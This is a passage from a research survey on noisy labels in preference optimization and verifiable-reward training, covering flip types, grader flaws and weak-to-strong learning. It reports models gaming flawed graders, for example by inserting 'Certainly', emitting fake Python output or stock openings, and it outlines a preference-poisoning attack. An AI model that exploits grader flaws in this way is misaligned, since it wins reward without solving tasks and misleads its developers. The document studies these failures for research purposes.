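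Some pairs may have no true preference that a label could contradict. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators who are unsure but have to answer anyway may give responses that don't reflect a preference. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), an annotator's choice matched the majority of the other annotators 66.2 percent of the time, but the remaining choices were not necessarily mistakes. About 66 percent of the annotators' tendency to prefer the better answers was associated with length, but the better answers in that dataset were also longer. Estimates of the flip rate therefore depend on what counts as an error. This includes the figure of over 20 percent that *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) gives for some preference datasets.

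Even where a true preference exists, you can't tell from a single label whether somebody reversed a close call. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, proved this for a case in which the true scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ are known and a label is equally likely to be reversed or not. The best possible test for a reversal is then wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|s_A-s_B|})$. This error rate is 40 percent for a pair on which people prefer A 60 percent of the time, and 1 percent if they prefer A 99 percent of the time.

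### Random flips and flips that depend on length

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train on these labels. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, and doesn't need a separate model to score answers.

Early tests flipped labels at random. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. Flipping 40 percent of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy at predicting the preferred reply from 63.6 to 55.2 percent. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) used the same protocol and added flips that depend on reply length. The table gives the percent accuracy of DPO; Dr. DPO, a variant designed to resist wrong labels; and GAPO, the method proposed in the 2026 paper.

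| Method and flips | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, length-dependent | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, length-dependent | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |
| GAPO, random | 66.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| GAPO, length-dependent | 66.8 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 56.6 | 52.0 |

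When 10 percent of labels are flipped, random flips lower DPO's score by one point, while length-dependent flips lower it by nearly 12, to near chance. This is good evidence that flips tied to a simple feature can do much more harm than random ones at the same rate. Under length-dependent flips, Dr. DPO does well at 10 percent but falls below chance at higher rates, presumably because it has learned the pattern in the flips. DPO scores higher with 20 percent length-dependent flips than with 10 percent, so individual figures may be off by a few points.

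Luo and colleagues found a similar difference in simulations in which the true score was a weighted sum of features. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40 percent, the angle between the true weights and the weights that DPO learned was 0.38 radians with random flips and 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The second simulation also used skewed features, but with correct labels the angles in the two simulations were almost the same (0.150 and 0.153), so the skew alone doesn't explain the difference.

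Luo and colleagues used only random flips in their language-model experiment, and these did considerable harm. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small open model, with DPO on about 20,000 comparisons. A separate model compared its answers with those of models trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The win rate was 45.9 percent with 10 percent of labels flipped, 41.7 with 20 and 34.5 with 30, where 50 would mean equal quality. Their method, which gives less weight to labels that the model contradicts, won between 53 and 55 percent at all three rates.

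Random flips can also strengthen a bias that was already in the data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used human choices to train reward models, which predict the scores of answers. One model's accuracy stayed above 61 percent with up to 30 percent of the choices flipped at random. But as the flip rate rose from zero to 50 percent, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

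Systematic errors aren't always worse than random ones. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), annotators rated which answer they preferred and how strongly. Systematic shifts in the ratings left reward-model accuracy between 80.8 and 84.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent without noise. Random noise lowered it to 80.4 percent at a noise level of 25 percent and to 75.7 percent at 50 percent. These results are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of noise don't have matching flip rates and a shifted rating can still favour the same answer.

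An attacker can choose which preference labels to flip based on their effect on training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses a simplified form of DPO in which each answer's log-probability depends linearly on fixed features. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the model has learned so far. An attacker can therefore add up the effects of many flips without retraining the model for each set, which makes the attack much easier than label flipping in general. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that removes or down-weights the most influential pairs.

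### A training loss for flips that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, built a loss called FA-DPO that allows each pair its own flip rate. If $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice, DPO minimises $-\log p$, while FA-DPO minimises

$$-\log\bigl[(1-\varepsilon(x))\,p+\varepsilon(x)\,(1-p)\bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the noisy posterior of the recorded choice. A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon(x)$ from the lengths of the two answers, the predictability of their text and the gap between their scores. Training fits this flip model first, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

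In FA-DPO, the estimated flip rate changes how much each label affects the update. Suppose the language model assigns a recorded choice a probability of 10 percent. DPO gives that label a weight of 0.90. FA-DPO gives it a weight of 0.21 if the estimated flip rate is 20 percent and zero if it is 50 percent. At 80 percent the weight is −0.07, so the label counts slightly in favour of the opposite choice.

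To test the loss, Xu and colleagues scored every pair with another logistic model and flipped the labels of all pairs that scored above a threshold. The local flip rate was therefore 100 percent for some kinds of pair and zero for the rest. The table gives results in percent for Pythia-1B on HH_Golden, a dataset in which one answer is usually clearly better. For the win rate, another language model judged the trained model's answers against those of the same model before preference training.

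| Flip rate | DPO: accuracy / win rate | FA-DPO: accuracy / win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 / 87 | 99.6 / 89 |
| 10% | 93.5 / 34 | 99.2 / 89 |
| 20% | 83.5 / 30 | 98.1 / 83 |
| 30% | 73.3 / 21 | 99.0 / 88 |
| 40% | 58.6 / 27 | 98.8 / 79 |

DPO's accuracy stays close to $1-\varepsilon$, as expected if the model learned which kinds of pairs had flipped labels and applied the same rule to the test pairs. Its win rate falls much faster, from 87 to 34 percent when only 10 percent of the labels are flipped. Accuracy on fixed pairs can therefore greatly understate the damage to what a model writes.

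FA-DPO's advantage is probably larger here than it would be with human errors, because a logistic model produced the flips and FA-DPO fits a logistic model. Xu and colleagues limited FA-DPO's model to length features to make the match less exact. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, with no flips added, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2 to 73.1 percent but left the win rate at about 67 percent. The main experiments lack a comparison with random flips at the same rates, so they don't show how much of DPO's drop in performance comes from which labels were flipped.

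Methods designed for random noise may not work when the noise depends on the input. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested preference labels in simulated control tasks and found that existing denoising methods had difficulty detecting feature-dependent errors.

### How a grader's error rate can grow during training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on answers that it writes itself. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a grader gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The widely used GRPO algorithm then computes each answer's advantage,

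$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

The input is now a prompt with one answer, and the true class is whether that answer is correct. Suppose the grader accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones (false negatives), regardless of what the answers contain. This is class-dependent noise, and the average reward for correct answers exceeds that for wrong ones by $J=1-a-b$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes a theory in which training improves the model more slowly when $J$ is small but positive, does not improve it when $J$ is zero, and makes it worse when $J$ is negative.

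The usual definition of label noise describes one round of this training well but not the whole process. In ordinary classification, the inputs stay the same while the classifier changes, but here the model writes the answers that the grader marks. Suppose a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1 percent of the model's wrong answers contain it, so the false positive rate starts at 1 percent. Training makes rewarded answers more common, so the phrase can spread until the grader accepts nearly every wrong answer. The $2\varepsilon$ bound does not rule this out, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over inputs and training changes the inputs.

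Graders have flaws of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the false positive rate of Llama-3-70B, a language model used as a grader, to 80.6 percent on average. Rule-based maths checkers more often err by rejecting correct answers. Four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that matched the reference but were written differently.

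### Random errors and errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic grader errors on sums of several decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly. They trained two models for up to 500 steps, with these accuracies on new sums:

| Grader's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
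| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

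The models started at 20.6 and 16.2 percent. Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors delay learning but hardly change final performance. This conclusion fits Qwen3-1.7B better than OLMo3-7B, which finished 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid the kinds of answers that were wrongly rejected. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false positives are more dangerous because the model can earn the reward without solving the problem. Once nearly every answer in a group earns a reward, the advantages vanish and learning stops.

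Whether training stalls or collapses depends on what tends to accompany the rewarded feature. With the "Certainly" flaw, the model added the word to mostly correct reasoning, while with the "python" flaw it wrote Python-like code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a feature. They trained OLMo3-7B once for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a grader that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it appeared in only 5.9 percent of answers at the start and became rarer during training. The model trained with that phrase reached an accuracy of about 89 percent.

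The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors on only one side of the right value. This lowered the initial false positive rate but gave worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B.

These experiments don't compare random and systematic errors at equal rates throughout training. The near-miss grader accepted almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and a random grader that accepted every wrong answer would also teach the model nothing. Isolating the effect of where the errors fall would require a random grader continually adjusted to match the systematic grader's error rate, and Egashira and colleagues didn't include this control.

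In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and reversed 10 percent of the test results. They held this error rate fixed and varied how the errors clustered, but did not tie the errors to features of the answers.

| Results reversed together | Final reward on correct tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.884 |
| All tests for all programs in a group | 0.883 |
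| One test for all programs in a group | 0.881 |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 |
| One test for one program | 0.852 |

Errors shared by a whole group did almost no harm. The way GRPO computes advantages may explain part of this. If all eight programs in a group are correct, reversing all their results gives them the same reward, 0, so the group has no effect on training. Reversing only one program's results gives that program an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others 0.38, although all eight are equally good. The differences in final reward are small, and the three noisiest comparisons are based on two runs each.

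Training with a language model as the grader reached a best reward of 0.871 when the grader had 30 billion parameters and 0.704 when it had 4 billion. Training with correct tests reached 0.900. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the two graders differ in both the rate and the structure of their errors.

Flaws in real graders don't always grow during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge accepted stock openings, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out tests almost unchanged, and the number of wrong programs they accepted didn't grow over 800 steps. A flaw is apparently much more harmful if the model can find a general way to trigger it.

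### The dispute over learning from wrong answers

In some experiments, RLVR seemed hardly to need correct rewards, but the results varied by model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

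One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Given 60 percent of the text of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. Other researchers attribute the gains to a detail of the training algorithm that strengthens behaviors the model already had, or to the strength of the starting model. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

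Shao and colleagues had also trained the Qwen model on reference answers that were all supposed to be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct, usually because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. After checking the full dataset, they removed 16.4 percent of it. On MATH-500, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

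This refutes the claim that a model can learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answers, but not the evidence that RLVR tolerates random errors. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent, so this tolerance depends on the model.

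Results with partly wrong reference answers vary too. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points when 10 percent were wrong and 9.8 points when all were. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct references with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Most combinations of model and subject lost little with up to 30 percent of references wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent in maths and science but got worse at 50 percent on graph problems, as did Llama models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training still worked well when 60 percent of the answers were random wrong ones, but at 90 percent it did worse than training on a single correct example.

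A wrong reference answer doesn't always produce a wrong reward, because the grader still correctly rejects a different wrong answer from the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a model's own majority answer as the reference. At the start of training, 37 percent of the references were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Two datasets with the same share of wrong references can therefore produce very different rates of wrong rewards.

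Zhu and Kang made the most direct comparison of random and natural-looking errors by training a model on two kinds of reference answers, all of them wrong. Random numbers left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points less accurate than before training, while the model's own wrong answers did less harm. But the model often matched its own earlier mistakes and could seldom match a random number, so the reward errors differed in frequency as well as placement, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

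Zhu and Kang studied human errors by checking 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and correcting the 372 (62 percent) that were wrong. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is strong evidence that real labelling errors reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show whether human errors are worse than random ones, because the study didn't test random errors at the same rate.

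They also tested a correction for noisy rewards and gave it the true error rates. It did not consistently improve results on either the maths problems or the database queries. The correction assumes that error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, but these errors depend on the question.

### Labels from weaker models

Developers may also have to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, such as when the task is too difficult for people to label reliably. The weaker model's errors fall on cases that are hard for it or that it has learned to label wrongly. If the strong model can recognise those cases, it can learn to repeat the errors.

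*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared strong models trained on labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. One set of labels came from a weak model. The others had errors on random examples, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the examples about which a strong model trained on correct labels was most or least confident. Errors on the most confident examples resemble GapMax noise, and errors on the least confident ones resemble GapMin noise. The strong model's accuracy varied "wildly" across the sets of labels. With the weak model's labels, it often improved at first, then got worse as it learned the weak model's errors. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

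Later theory explains part of this. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives an example in which a student that fits the weak labels exactly gains nothing over its teacher, so any improvement depends on the student not copying some of the teacher's errors. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) studied a simplified model in which the weak labels are barely better than guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either learns to classify correctly or does no better than guessing.

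If the weaker model acts as a grader, it can err more often as the strong model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from stronger ones. In another study, a weak judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent, while a strong judge showed no such trend. The two judges differed both in overall accuracy and in where they made errors, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Separating them would require a version of the 2023 experiment for reinforcement learning, with graders that make the same number of errors but on different answers.
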